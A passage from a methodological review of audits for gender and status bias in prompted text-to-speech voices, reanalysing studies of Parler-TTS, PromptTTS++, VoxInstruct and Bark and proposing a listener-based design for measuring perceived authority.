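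The transcript is a second source of error. In their steering paper, Chen and colleagues compared Whisper's transcripts with the text the models were supposed to speak. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, was 18% for Parler-TTS Mini and 25% for Large, but only 0.6% for another system, PromptTTS++. Whisper can evidently transcribe clear synthetic speech, so most of the errors on Parler-TTS probably come from garbled or skipped words in the audio. If Whisper leaves out a garbled word, its duration still counts, so the measured speaking rate is too low.

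Transcription errors also depend on the style prompt. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence telling the model not to infer gender from the occupation or persona, the error rate fell to 13% on Mini and rose to 32% on Large. An auditor comparing two prompts therefore can't assume that these errors cancel out.

One of Kuan and Lee's results shows how much a single bad clip can distort an average. For "auditor" on Mini v0.1, they report 5.1 syllables per second with a margin of 1.1, whereas nearly every other job on that model is close to 4.5 with a margin of 0.1. The word and phoneme rates for "auditor" are normal. One clip out of 500 with a miscounted rate of nearly 300 syllables per second would explain both the high average and the wide margin. Using medians would have prevented this distortion. Researchers can also compare each transcript with the intended text, exclude clips that differ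 too much, and report how many they excluded for each prompt.

The empty prompt is a poor baseline for speaking rate on Large v1. It produced 8.9 phonemes per second, while the job, person and scenery prompts all produced about 12. Every occupation would seem to speed up the voice by about a third if compared with the empty prompt.

### The emotion classifier

Kuan and Lee used emotion2vec, a network that learns from unlabelled speech and assigns emotion labels. Their tables list eight labels: angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad, surprised and other. None of these corresponds to "brisk", "soothing" or "commanding", so a nurse who sounds soothing and a CEO who sounds brisk might both be labelled neutral.

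They did not compare these labels with human judgments. On Large v1, the classifier called 30% of the "nurse" clips sad, although the transcripts are everyday remarks about parties, traffic and lost glasses. Some voices may really have sounded subdued, or the classifier may tend to label flat reading as sad. If it does so equally for every job, comparisons between jobs would change little, but the percentages would be hard to interpret.

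In the tables for Mini v1, 5% to 9% of clips with no prompt or a scenery sentence are labelled "other". For every job and person prompt, the figures for "other", "disgusted", "fearful" and "surprised" are exactly zero. The prompts are unlikely to have caused this. More likely, the classifier had fewer labels available in one set of runs. If so, the jobs on that model can be compared with each other but not with the no-prompt or scenery controls.

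### Did the jobs change the delivery?

Kuan and Lee conclude that occupation had no significant effect on emotion or speaking rate, but they describe no test for either. Their full results allow a rough check. If every job had the same underlying rate of happy clips, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 or 11 percentage points between the highest and lowest shares, given 500 clips per job and more than a hundred jobs. The table compares this with the actual gap.

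| Model | Lowest share of happy clips | Highest share of happy clips | Gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large v1 | 17.4% ("sewer") | 30.4% ("academic editor") | 13 points | 10 points |
| Mini v1 | 24.6% ("attendant") | 35.4% ("teacher") | 11 points | 10 points |
| Mini v0.1 | 28.6% ("librarian") | 39.2% ("carpenter") | 11 points | 11 points |
| Mini Expresso | 37.0% ("sewer") | 65.8% ("HR professional") | 29 points | 11 points |

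On the first three models, the jobs differ about as much as chance would predict, so Kuan and Lee's conclusion is reasonable. It doesn't hold for Mini Expresso, the model fine-tuned on expressive speech, where the gender mix can't explain all of the variation. "Receptionist" and "nurse" both produced women's voices at least 97% of the time, but 60% of the receptionist clips were labelled happy, compared with 43% of the nurse clips.

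The model's delivery clearly changes with the wording of the prompt, but this still doesn't show that the model has learned how people in these jobs talk. The job may have little to do with it. On Mini Expresso, the share of happy clips varies almost as much across the ten scenery sentences, from 35% for the sun setting behind mountains to 60% for a river flowing calmly through a forest. The job with the lowest share, "sewer", is also the word for a drain, while "tailor", which means nearly the same as the intended job, had 53% happy clips.

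Speaking rates also differ slightly, but by more than chance. On Mini Expresso, they range from 12.0 phonemes per second for "laborer" to 13.2 for "paramedic", with margins of 0.1 to 0.2. The same two jobs are slowest and fastest on Mini v0.1, but this only weakly confirms the result because Mini Expresso was made from Mini v0.1. The scenery sentences on Mini Expresso also cover nearly the same range, from 11.9 to 12.9. For a sentence of 55 phonemes, the difference between the two jobs is about 0.4 seconds.

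### No effect, or no ability to show one?

The other three models showed no emotion effect. The prompts may have had no effect, the classifier may have missed one, or the models may be unable to turn a role into a way of speaking.

The classifier probably isn't the whole explanation, because it detected large differences on Mini Expresso. But it could have missed subtler changes, or changes it has no label for.

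There is better evidence that the models have limited control over pitch and speed. Lin and colleagues gave five systems direct instructions about loudness, pitch, speed and emotion, with adverbs from "slightly" to "extremely". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts produced clearly separate pitch ranges for high and low voices, and its speed rose steadily from "extremely slow" to "extremely fast". The other four systems, including Parler-TTS Large v1 and Mini v1, showed small or inconsistent changes in pitch and speed. If a model barely slows down when a user asks for slow speech, it probably won't give a librarian a slow voice either, even if it associates librarians with slow speech. The wording of the instructions may have contributed to Parler-TTS's results, since it was trained on descriptions of speakers and Lin and colleagues used commands such as "Speak in a Very High tone".

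At least five listeners also rated each clip. Only gpt-4o-mini-tts reliably sounded more emotionally intense when the prompt asked for more intensity. No system conveyed age well. When the prompt asked gpt-4o-mini-tts for an elderly voice, listeners heard an adult in 163 of 180 judgments and an elderly speaker in 5. The product's preset voices may explain much of this failure. In an audit of job prompts, if "CEO" and "chef" both produce a middle-aged voice, the cause may be the available voices rather than either word.

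Human ratings of emotion are also noisy. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was only 0.17 and 0.23 on the two tasks that involved emotional intensity. An auditor checking an emotion classifier against listeners' ratings needs several ratings per clip, and even then listeners are unlikely to agree closely on small differences.

The transcript may also have limited the effect of the job prompts. *Emotion prompting*, an experiment by the open-source AI organisation LAION, tested the MOSS-8B voice-acting model with very emotional texts and 20 styles of instruction. Software scored each clip for the intended emotion. The table shows the average scores for a neutral instruction, which asked for an even tone, and for the highest-scoring style.

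| Emotion | Neutral instruction | Highest-scoring style |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.09 | 3.38 |
| Fear | 1.95 | 2.84 |
| Sadness | 1.87 | 2.36 |

When the text was furious, clips made with an instruction to speak in an even tone scored almost as high for anger as those made with the highest-scoring other style. This neutral instruction also scored highest for surprise. The instruction to act as a method actor, the closest of the 20 instructions to an occupation prompt, scored 2.69 for anger, below the neutral instruction, but 2.50 for fear, above it.

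These comparisons are rough because each average comes from only 12 clips, and the highest of 20 noisy averages will usually be above its true value. The software's scores may also reflect the words and not just the tone of voice. Still, the results support LAION's conclusion that the emotion in a voice comes mostly from the text. Kuan and Lee's everyday remarks contain little emotion for a voice to express, which may have made the emotion labels similar for every job.

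An audit can separate these explanations by adding prompts with a known target, such as "speak very slowly" or "sound delighted", to the same run. If the measured speed or emotion doesn't change for these prompts, finding no difference between "nurse" and "CEO" is weak evidence against stereotyping. To find out whether the model or the classifier is at fault, the auditor can run the classifier on recordings of actors expressing known emotions. If it labels those recordings correctly but detects no delight in the model's clips, the model is more likely at fault. Kuan and Lee included neither check.

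Occupation prompts are more likely to affect delivery in systems that follow direct instructions well. Of the five systems Lin and colleagues tested, only gpt-4o-mini-tts does, but they did not give it occupation prompts. Chen and colleagues' two 2026 papers extend the gender measurements to VoxInstruct and PromptTTS++ but don't compare pitch, pace or emotion between jobs. Mini Expresso is the only model in these audits with clear differences in emotion between job prompts, and its emotion varies almost as much between scenery sentences.

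## Measuring perceived authority with listeners

Authority is an impression that listeners form, so an auditor has to ask them whether a "CEO" voice sounds more in charge than a "chef" voice. Pitch, pace and emotion labels can't replace listeners' judgments. The link between pitch and authority, for example, depends on the speaker and the language. *Forming social impressions from voices in native and foreign languages* compares ratings of Spanish voices with the results of an earlier study. In that study, higher pitch made men's voices sound less dominant and women's voices more dominant. None of the vocal properties from the earlier study predicted how dominant the Spanish voices sounded.

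### Competence, warmth and authority

Psychologists group most impressions of other people under competence and warmth. Competence covers traits related to ability, such as intelligence and dominance (Oleszkiewicz, Pisanski and colleagues, 2016, *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*). Warmth covers a person's apparent intentions, such as kindness and sincerity. Researchers who study attitudes to accents make a similar distinction between status traits ("educated", "confident") and solidarity traits ("friendly", "kind").

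Authority is mostly a matter of status, which people can gain in different ways. *Perceived differences in social status between speaker and listener* distinguishes dominance, which rests on force and intimidation, from prestige, which rests on knowledge and skill. A chef shouting orders and a surgeon explaining an operation both have authority, but listeners might rate them very differently on "forceful" and "knowledgeable". An audit that measures only how "authoritative" a voice sounds would miss this difference.

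Oleszkiewicz and colleagues measured how much pitch alone changes such impressions. They recorded four men and four women saying a series of vowels, and made a higher and a lower version of each voice. Fifty adults, 27 of them blind, rated the speakers' competence and warmth from 1 to 7. Lowering women's voices from an average of 251 Hz to 190 Hz raised their competence ratings by about 1.0 point and cut their warmth ratings by about 0.4. Lowering men's voices from 137 Hz to 82 Hz raised competence by about 0.6 and had no clear effect on warmth. Blind and sighted listeners responded similarly to pitch on both traits.

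These pitch changes are large. If the effect were proportional, a 10 Hz drop would raise perceived competence by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

### Lower pitch and votes

Klofstad, Anderson and Peters asked people to vote for the higher or lower version of the same recorded voice (*Sounds like a winner*, 2012). Both men and women chose the lower version of male and female voices. Klofstad, Anderson and Nowicki repeated the test with 803 listeners and also asked about the speakers' traits (*Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders*, 2015). Five men and five women recorded the sentence "I urge you to vote for me this November", and software raised and lowered the pitch of each recording. The table shows how often listeners picked the lower version, where 50% would mean no preference. Each range covers the averages for male and female listeners.

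| Question | Men's voices | Women's voices |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more competent? | 61–62% | 71–76% |
| Who is stronger? | 72% | 74–78% |
| Who is older? | 77–78% | 83–84% |
| Who would you vote for? | 60–61% | 67–76% |

The preference was stronger for women's voices, although the two versions were closer together for women (3.7 semitones) than for men (5.8).

The effect on perceived status also appears outside the United States. Aung, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Voice Pitch on Social Perceptions Vary With Relational Mobility*, tested 2,647 listeners in 22 nations with a neutral sentence about a rainbow. Men heard pairs of men's voices and chose the speaker who sounded more respected, admired, talented and successful. The odds of choosing the lower voice were 1.93 to 1, a probability of about 66% (89% interval roughly 60% to 72%). The odds were similar, 2.03 to 1, for judgments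 of who would win a fight. Women did not judge status, and no one judged the status of women's voices. The effect may not be universal. *Vocal communication across cultures*, a review, describes a study of the Tsimané, forager-farmers in Bolivia, in which lower pitch did not raise judgments of prestige.

Preferences can also depend on the job. Anderson and Klofstad (2012), in *Preference for Leaders with Masculine Voices Holds*, held mock elections for a school board and for president of a parent-teacher organization, positions that women often hold in the United States. Men and women both still preferred women with lower voices. Men also preferred men with lower voices, but women had no clear preference between the higher and lower men's voices. A listener who knows that a voice belongs to a "nurse" may therefore judge it by a different standard, so an auditor should hide the job title.

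### The voices of real executives

Mayew, Parsons and Venkatachalam (2013), in *Voice pitch and the labor market success of male chief executive officers*, studied 792 men who ran public companies. A voice 22.1 Hz lower (the gap between the upper and lower quartiles) was associated with a firm $440 million larger and $187,000 more in annual pay. The study does not show that the voice caused either difference.

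Their sample contains only men who had already become CEOs, so it doesn't show whether a deep voice helps a man get the job. Cannon and Lynch (2023), in *CEOs, Masculinity, and Language*, compared CEOs with chief financial officers in more than 100,000 audio clips. A more masculine voice went with a higher probability of being CEO among women and a lower one among men. On boards with the most women, a one-standard-deviation increase in a woman's vocal masculinity went with an 11.8% higher probability of being CEO. On the most male-dominated boards, the same increase in a man's vocal masculinity went with a 13.2% lower probability. Among CEOs of both sexes, those with more masculine voices earned more, which fits the earlier result on pay. The figures come from a working paper, but they make it hard to say that a realistic male CEO should have an unusually deep voice.

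Sounding like a leader is also different from leading well. Truninger, Ruderman and colleagues (2020), in *Sounds like a leader*, recorded 197 managers giving short campaign speeches in a simulated company. Software scored how captivating each speaker sounded in the first 30 seconds. Managers with higher scores tended to get more votes (a standardized coefficient of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship), but their actual bosses did not tend to rate them as more effective (−0.07). The voters also heard what the candidates said, which the analysis did not control for, so the voice may not explain the whole effect on votes.

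The software, VoiceVibes, was trained on 720,000 human ratings, and one of the study's authors worked for the company that makes it. An auditor who wanted to use such a tool instead of recruiting listeners would first need to check its scores against people's ratings of synthetic voices, because it was trained on ratings of human speakers.

### Thirty voices from ten adjectives

In *The Sound of Silencing*, Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026) asked a TTS system for a competent voice and had listeners describe the speaker. This reverses the usual experiment, in which listeners judge how competent a voice sounds.

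Ross and colleagues used Voice Design with the ElevenLabs TTS v2 model and the prompt "a voice that sounds [adjective]". Five adjectives were status traits (competent, confident, educated, intelligent and professional) and five were solidarity traits (considerate, friendly, kind, polite and warm). They ran each prompt three times, which gave 30 voices, and each voice read a neutral scientific fact. They then cut every recording to two or three words, about one second, to reduce the influence of the text.

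Sixty native English speakers from the United States and Canada each heard ten voices, so each voice received about 20 descriptions. Listeners chose an age band, gender and racial identity for the speaker, and described the accent in their own words. In a preliminary study, 15 other people had described voices without being prompted for particular traits. Of their 150 descriptions, 119 mentioned gender, 88 accent or origin, 82 age and 33 race.

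For 26 of the 30 voices, most listeners heard a man. These included all 15 status voices and 11 of the 15 solidarity voices. The four heard as women's were all three "kind" voices and one "friendly" voice. Most listeners described the speaker as white for 28 of the 30 voices. Listeners mostly described 18 voices as American and 9 as British, including all three "educated" and all three "polite" voices.

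*Kind is the Opposite of Competent*, a separate analysis by Ross, Hall-Lew and colleagues, reports acoustic measurements of the same voices. All three "competent" voices were low and fast, while two of the three "kind" voices were high and slow. The transcripts differed between the three runs of each prompt, so they may account for some of the variation in speed.

This experiment shows what kind of speaker the system produces for "competent", but nobody rated how competent, kind or authoritative the voices sounded. A listener might find the "kind" voices just as competent.

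### Does the status–solidarity contrast hold up?

From a mixed model, Ross and colleagues report that listeners were significantly more likely to hear the status voices as men's. They give the result as "p>0.001", presumably a typo for "p<0.001". About 20 people judged each voice, and a mixed model can account for this only if it includes a term for each voice. Ross and colleagues don't say whether theirs did. Without that term, the 20 judgments of a voice count as independent evidence about the system.

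Counting each voice once gives a simple exact test. Four of the 30 voices sounded like women's. If the type of adjective made no difference, the chance that all four would fall among the 15 solidarity voices is

15/30 × 14/29 × 13/28 × 12/27 = 0.050.

All four could equally have fallen among the status voices, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10. That is weak evidence for a general difference between status and solidarity adjectives.

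Most of the contrast also comes from a single word, "kind". Without it, the comparison is 15 of 15 against 11 of 12 (p = 0.44). Counting each adjective once, instead of each voice, gives the same p-value, because only two of the five solidarity adjectives produced any women's voices. Five positive words per trait are a small sample of the words users might type.

The link between "kind" and women's voices is better supported than the general contrast. If the four women's voices had been placed at random among the 30, the chance that any adjective would have received three of them is about 1 in 100, even after allowing for the choice of the most striking of the ten adjectives. The British accents also cluster more than expected by chance, since placing the nine British voices at random would give at least two adjectives only British voices about 0.6% of the time. But "educated" is a status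 word and "polite" is a solidarity word, and the nine voices split five to four between status and solidarity words. The accents therefore support links with particular words but provide little evidence of a link with status.

The overall skew is much stronger. If the system produced men's and women's voices equally often, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 4 would occur about 6 times in 100,000. The lack of variety in race and accent was just as clear, at least to these listeners. They all lived in North America, 72% of them were white, and they judged each voice from about one second of speech.

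The experiment can't show how much of the skew comes from the adjectives, because it had no control prompt, such as "a voice" with no adjective. The system may produce mostly white American men by default. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the system could associate such speakers with positive traits, or that such speakers could be very common in its training set. The scientific facts could also have contributed, if the system uses the transcript when it creates a voice.

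### Separating the voice from the words

*Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* comes closer to measuring authority directly. Its 120 listeners heard ten ElevenLabs voices, five male and five female, and chose three adjectives from a list of 36 for each clip. Confident, dominant, forceful, intense and serious were classed as dominant adjectives, and anxious, awkward, shy, submissive and timid as submissive ones. The researchers checked this grouping against published ratings of how much dominance each word conveys. Listeners chose dominant adjectives more often for the male voices and submissive ones more often for the female voices.

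Six of the voices had flirtatious personas, and the researchers generated each one with both a flirtatious script and neutral excerpts from the Rainbow Passage. Any difference between the two versions of a voice must come from the script or from how the system reads it. The table gives the share of the adjectives listeners chose that were sexual.

| Text | Female voices | Male voices |
|---|---|---|
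| Flirtatious script | 57% | 46% |
| Neutral passage | 36% | 18% |

The same voice can evidently sound seductive or authoritative depending on the words spoken. Without the script, the most common adjectives for two of the three male voices changed from words such as "seductive" and "creepy" to "confident", "serious" and "intense". The female voices kept more of their sexualised character.

The comparison between male and female voices is less reliable because it uses only five voices of each gender. The statistical models account for differences between listeners but not between voices, so one unusually forceful male voice could produce much of the gap. The prompts also differed, since all three flirtatious female voices came from prompts that mentioned breathiness, while the male prompts asked for smoothness.

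Choosing adjectives is quick, and listeners don't have to interpret a numerical scale. But a listener who is limited to three adjectives and picks "flirty", "sensual" and "playful" can't also pick "confident", even if the speaker sounds very confident. Separate rating scales avoid this problem, so they suit comparisons where the difference in authority may be small.

### A listening test for "chef" and "CEO"

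None of the audits cited here measured how authoritative listeners found voices generated from occupation prompts. The sexualised-personas study includes only one news anchor voice and one documentary narrator voice, and it compares voices by gender instead of by job. The following design for an open-voice system combines the most useful features of these experiments.

The auditor puts "chef", "CEO" and "person" into the same prompt templates, with "person" as the control. The auditor pairs every prompt with the same ten neutral sentences, such as lines from the Rainbow Passage, and chooses sentences that don't mention food, business or a person's gender. Clips of three to five seconds are better than one-second extracts because listeners need a whole sentence to hear pace and pauses. The auditor sets all clips to the same loudness and removes any with garbled words.

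Listeners compare women's voices with women's and men's with men's. Otherwise a difference in perceived authority might only reflect how many male voices each prompt produced, since people tend to associate leadership with men. *Gay- and Lesbian-Sounding Auditory Cues Elicit Stereotyping and Discrimination* calls this the "think-manager-think-male" effect. The auditor should not also match the voices on pitch, because "CEO" may make a voice sound more authoritative partly by lowering its pitch.

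A gender classifier can first sort the clips, and listeners can confirm its labels after they finish the ratings. The auditor then selects clips within each gender at random, not by ear. This can require a lot of audio. On Parler-TTS Large v1, only 6.6% of the "CEO" clips had men's voices, so getting 40 such clips would mean generating about 600.

**Questions.** Listeners don't see the prompts or learn that the study is about jobs. They rate each speaker from 1 to 7 on four statements:

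- This person is in charge.
- This person knows what they are talking about.
- This person is kind.
- This person is friendly.

The first two measure dominance and prestige, and the auditor reports them separately before averaging them into a status score. The last two measure solidarity. Asking "Does this sound like a CEO?" would instead measure how well the voice fits the listener's idea of a CEO.

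The number of voices matters more than the number of listeners. Suppose the true average ratings of voices from one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and individual ratings of the same voice have a standard deviation of 1.2. A pilot study should replace these assumed values with measured ones. The table shows the smallest difference between two prompts that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level.

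| Voices per prompt | Ratings per voice | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 15 | 0.6 points |
| 40 | 15 | 0.43 points |
| 40 | 60 | 0.39 points |
| 80 | 15 | 0.30 points |

With 40 voices, quadrupling the number of ratings barely helps, while doubling the number of voices helps a good deal. A listening test with only three voices per prompt, the number that Ross and colleagues had for each adjective, could detect only an enormous difference.

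A reasonable design uses 40 women's and 40 men's voices for each of the three prompts, or 240 voices in all. If 120 listeners rate 30 voices each, every voice can get 15 ratings. Each listener hears five women and five men from each prompt, in random order, so a listener who rates everyone highly affects all three prompts equally. The study could detect a difference of about 0.43 points within one gender, or 0.30 if the effect is similar in both. It would probably miss the effect of a 10 Hz drop in pitch alone.

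**Analysis.** The auditor averages the ratings for each voice before comparing prompts, or uses a mixed model with terms for the listener, the voice, the sentence and the prompt wording. The results within each gender can then be combined with the female-voice share to estimate what users would hear. Suppose the status scores were:

| Prompt | Women's voices | Men's voices |
|---|---|---|
| "CEO" | 4.6 | 5.0 |
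| "Chef" | 4.3 | 4.8 |

On Large v1, 93.4% of "CEO" voices and 85.6% of "chef" voices are female. The overall averages would be 4.63 for "CEO" and 4.37 for "chef", a difference of 0.25 points before rounding. Within-gender differences contribute +0.29, and the larger share of women's voices for "CEO" contributes −0.04, because these imaginary listeners gave women lower status scores.

In a fixed-voice system, the auditor can generate the same sentence in the same preset voice with both prompts and ask listeners which version sounds more in charge. This comparison is more sensitive because the speaker stays the same. The number of preset voices limits how far the result generalizes, so the auditor should include every preset voice the product offers.

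## Comparing voice models, and prompts that combine several cues

Kuan and Lee audited only Parler-TTS because they knew of no other open model that created the speaker from a style prompt alone. Their results could therefore reflect one project's training data and design. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen and colleagues compared Parler-TTS Mini and Large with two systems built differently. VoxInstruct has about 7 billion parameters and generates speech with a language model. PromptTTS++ has about 150 million and uses diffusion, which refines random noise into speech step by step.

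They tested 27 careers, 40 personality words and two levels of social status, with 100 clips per descriptor for each model.

### One cue at a time

The table gives the female-voice share in percent for some of the single descriptors.

| Descriptor | VoxInstruct | PromptTTS++ | Parler-TTS Large | Parler-TTS Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwife | 80 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Dental hygienist | 75 | 61 | 99 | 94 |
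| Electrician | 67 | 0 | 86 | 63 |
| High status | 72 | 0 | 83 | 72 |
| Low status | 37 | 12 | 25 | 75 |

On PromptTTS++, the career in the prompt almost determines the speaker's gender. The ten careers that Chen and colleagues class as female-leaning average 100% female voices, and the eleven they class as male-leaning average 3%. On VoxInstruct, the same two groups average 73% and 70% female. With about a thousand clips in each group, the margin of error on that 3-point gap is about 4 points, so VoxInstruct may not respond to career stereotypes at all. Chen and colleagues describe its shifts as moderate and perfectly aligned with traditional stereotypes, which is a stronger claim than these averages support.

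PromptTTS++ seems to give most prompts a man's voice unless they name certain jobs. It produced no women's voices for "high status" or for the personality words "creative", "structured" and "tense", and only 12% women's voices for "low status". The "high status" result therefore may not mean that the model associates power with men. The audit had no control prompt, so we can't confirm that the model defaults to men's voices.

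Status has a clearer effect on Parler-TTS Large, where the share falls from 83% for high status to 25% for low status. However, the audit used only one descriptor for each level, and other words for wealth or rank might have different effects.

The personality results are probably less precise than the design suggests. All 20 shares the paper reports for individual personality words are multiples of 5%, as if each came from 20 clips instead of 100. With 20 clips per word, chance alone would give the shares on VoxInstruct a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The published standard deviations for VoxInstruct's five groups of personality words are 8 to 14 points, so most of the differences between words on that model could be noise.

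### Adding status and personality to a job

Users often write more than a job title. To test longer descriptions, Chen and colleagues picked two strongly female-leaning and two strongly male-leaning words from both the careers and the personality words. They combined these with each other and with the two status levels to make 32 pairs and 32 triples, and again generated 100 clips for each combination.

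In the main example, from PromptTTS++, the prompt "nurse" alone produced a woman's voice 99% of the time, but describing the nurse as high-status and reckless lowered this to 17%. The results table lists 17% as the average of four such prompts, so the exact figure for this prompt may be different.

Most of the drop seems to come from status. When Chen and colleagues added only high status to the female-leaning careers, the share fell to 40%, but it stayed at 100% when they added only a male-leaning personality word. They call this the "binding effect", meaning that the effect of a cue depends on the words around it. An audit of job titles alone would miss such changes.

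### How the interaction score works

To measure whether two cues affect each other, Chen and colleagues calculate an interaction score in three steps.

1. Convert each female-voice share *P* into log-odds, *L* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)). A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39.
2. Add the log-odds of the two separate cues. The sum is the prediction for the combined prompt if neither cue changes the effect of the other.
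3. Subtract this prediction from the log-odds of the combined prompt.

As a formula, the score for cues A and B is

*I*(A, B) = *L*(A and B) − *L*(A) − *L*(B).

On VoxInstruct, for example, high status has a share of 72% and "midwife" has 80%. Their log-odds, 0.94 and 1.39, add up to 2.33, which corresponds to a share of 91%. The prompts that combined high status with a female-leaning career produced 86%, or log-odds of 1.82. The score is 1.82 minus 2.33, or about −0.5, close to the published −0.52. For three cues, the formula subtracts the three separate log-odds and the three pair scores.

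Chen and colleagues call an interaction strong if its score is above 2.8 or below −2.8 and a permutation test, which shuffles the labels at random, gives a p-value below 0.01. PromptTTS++ has many strong interactions by that standard, but two problems with the formula account for much of their size.

### Scores created by the formula

Log-odds are undefined for a share of 0% or 100%, because the calculation would take the logarithm of zero or divide by zero. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they handled these cases, but their published scores match the results of replacing 0% with 1% and 100% with 99%.

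High status produced no women's voices on PromptTTS++. The male-leaning personality words produced none either, and nor did the two together. Nothing changed when the cues met, yet the score is

−4.60 − (−4.60 − 4.60) = +4.60,

where 4.60 is ln(0.99 / 0.01). This counts as a strong interaction towards women's voices in a set of clips that had practically none. With a limit of 0.1% instead of 1%, the score would have been +6.91.

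The figure +4.60 appears three times in the PromptTTS++ results. It appears again for male-leaning careers with male-leaning personality words, where all the shares are also at or near zero, and for female-leaning careers with male-leaning personality words, where all the voices were women's with or without the personality word.

The same replacement inflates the score of −5.78 that Chen and colleagues cite for the high-status, reckless nurse and similar prompts. The limit accounts for −4.60 of that score. The other −1.18 is the change in log-odds as the share falls from 40% for prompts with high status and a female-leaning career to 17% once the personality word is added. That drop is real in these data, but it is much smaller than a reader would infer from −5.78.

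The other problem is the default. The formula treats 50% as the share with no cues, since the log-odds of 50% are zero. Suppose instead that a model produces 75.7% female voices by default, as Parler-TTS Large v1 did in Kuan and Lee's audit, and that neither cue has any effect. All three shares are then 75.7%, with log-odds of 1.14, and the score is

1.14 − 1.14 − 1.14 = −1.14.

A model that ignores both cues should get a pair score of zero, but its score is negative. For three cues with no effect, the error is positive, at +1.14. An auditor can correct the pair score by adding the log-odds of a control prompt, but this audit has no control prompt.

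### A check that doesn't need the default

A comparison of four combined prompts avoids both problems as long as none of the shares is close to 0% or 100%. These are the shares for status and career on PromptTTS++:

| | Female-leaning careers | Male-leaning careers |
|---|---|---|
| High status | 40% | 20% |
| Low status | 69% | 39% |

Going from low to high status lowers the log-odds by 1.21 for the female-leaning careers and by 0.94 for the male-leaning careers. These drops would be equal if status and career didn't interact. They differ by 0.27, but the margin of error is about 0.6 even if every clip is independent, so there is no clear evidence of an interaction. The published scores for the same four groups are −0.41, +7.81, −1.81 and +6.14. Two are large because high status and the male-leaning careers each have a share at or near zero when used separately, and the formula predicts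 a share even closer to zero when they are combined.

Combining two cues that each produced almost no female voices unexpectedly produced 20% female voices. A longer prompt may give different results from a short one, whatever words it contains. Results for Kuan and Lee's scenery sentences, which don't mention a person, varied by nearly 60 points on Parler-TTS Large.

### What is left of the three patterns

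Chen and colleagues describe three patterns across the models. Cues add up smoothly on VoxInstruct, male-leaning cues override the others on PromptTTS++, and Parler-TTS shows a ceiling of female voices.

VoxInstruct's combined prompts all produced between 65% and 90% female voices, and its interaction scores were small. But a model would also get small scores if most cues had little effect. The main exception is low status, which produced 37% female voices on its own. Combined with a career, the share rose to 68% or 73%, about the same as for careers alone. If the two cues added up, low status should have kept the share well below that. These results are better described as a weak response to most cues than as an additive one.

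In PromptTTS++, some male-leaning cues change the effect of a job, but not in general. The table gives the shares for all three cues together.

| Status and career | Female-leaning personality | Male-leaning personality |
|---|---|---|
| High status, female-leaning career | 100% | 17% |
| Low status, female-leaning career | 100% | 100% |
| High status, male-leaning career | 59% | almost 0% |
| Low status, male-leaning career | 52% | 64% |

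The male-leaning personality words greatly reduce the share of women's voices when the prompt mentions high status, but not when it mentions low status. Male-leaning cues overriding the others doesn't explain this interaction, because low status also leans male on this model. Low status, a male-leaning career and a male-leaning personality word each produce few women's voices alone, but together they produce 64%.

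**Parler-TTS.** Both models, Large and Mini, lean female, as Kuan and Lee had found for version 1. In Chen and colleagues' results, the share of female voices was at or near 99% for female-leaning career and personality words used separately, but combining the two lowered it to 92% on Large and 82% on Mini. This contradicts their argument that stacking female-leaning cues has no further effect because the share is already at its ceiling of about 99%.

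Part of this fall probably comes from how Chen and colleagues chose the words. If an auditor picks the most extreme words out of 67 based on a limited number of clips, some will have scored as extreme by chance and will score closer to the average in the next test.

The paper doesn't discuss its most regular result. On Parler-TTS Large, low status divides the odds of a woman's voice by 6 to 10 relative to high status in all six comparisons that include a career, whatever the other words are. So a cue comes closest to having a constant, additive effect in the model with the supposed ceiling.

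### The same models seven months later

Chen and colleagues tested the four models again for their October 2026 paper on steering. They used a benchmark with the same number of prompts of each type as the earlier audit. The table compares the average share of female voices for combined prompts. The figures for *The Binding Effect* are averages of its published groups, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

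| Model | Two cues, *The Binding Effect* | Two cues, steering paper | Three cues, *The Binding Effect* | Three cues, steering paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxInstruct | 76% | 62% | 77% | 56% |
| PromptTTS++ | 51% | 24% | 62% | 20% |
| Parler-TTS Large | 73% | 64% | 67% | 61% |
| Parler-TTS Mini | 75% | 79% | 71% | 78% |

The two audits got very different results for PromptTTS++, although the averages for single careers are similar (48% and 53%). With more than 3,000 clips for each figure, the fall from 62% to 20% is too large to be due to chance. The earlier audit may have used a different set of extreme words for each model, while the later one used the same set for all four. Different transcripts or random seeds could also have contributed. Until someone repeats the audit with a fixed, published list of word combinations, the interaction between status and personality on PromptTTS++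 has been shown for only one set of prompts.

The later figures also show that adding cues does not always make the voice more stereotyped. On Parler-TTS Large, prompts with only a career produced 88% female voices, compared with 64% for prompts with two cues and 61% for prompts with three.

### When the job is in the spoken text

In all of these tests, the job appears in the style prompt. Puhach and colleagues instead put it in the transcript that Bark reads aloud. They adapted sentences from WinoBias, for example "I work as a developer. I argued with the designer", and generated ten clips for each of 26 jobs.

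The researchers conclude that Bark has no systematic gender bias for jobs. It used a female voice in 60% of clips for jobs stereotyped as women's and 62% for jobs stereotyped as men's. Bark does respond to more strongly gendered language. Sentences with words such as "tutu" and "belle" averaged 65% female voices, compared with 50% for sentences with words associated with men.

The result for jobs rules out a large effect like the one on PromptTTS++, but not a small one. If the 26 jobs divide evenly between the two groups, each average is based on about 130 clips, and the margin of error for the gap between the averages is about 12 points.

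The choice of sentences may also have hidden an effect. WinoBias pairs a job stereotyped as male with one stereotyped as female, so a sentence in which a developer argues with a designer contains both cues. Bark could be responding to the wrong job, or to both. Sentences that mention only one job would test this more cleanly.

Seven jobs leaned toward the same gender in both runs. Of these, only "mechanic" had mostly men's voices. The other six had mostly women's voices, including "CEO", "cook" and "analyst", which WinoBias classifies as male jobs.

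With only ten clips per job, a lean in a single run means little. If a job's true female-voice share is 60%, about Bark's average for the job sentences, the probability of reaching the cut-off of seven women's voices is

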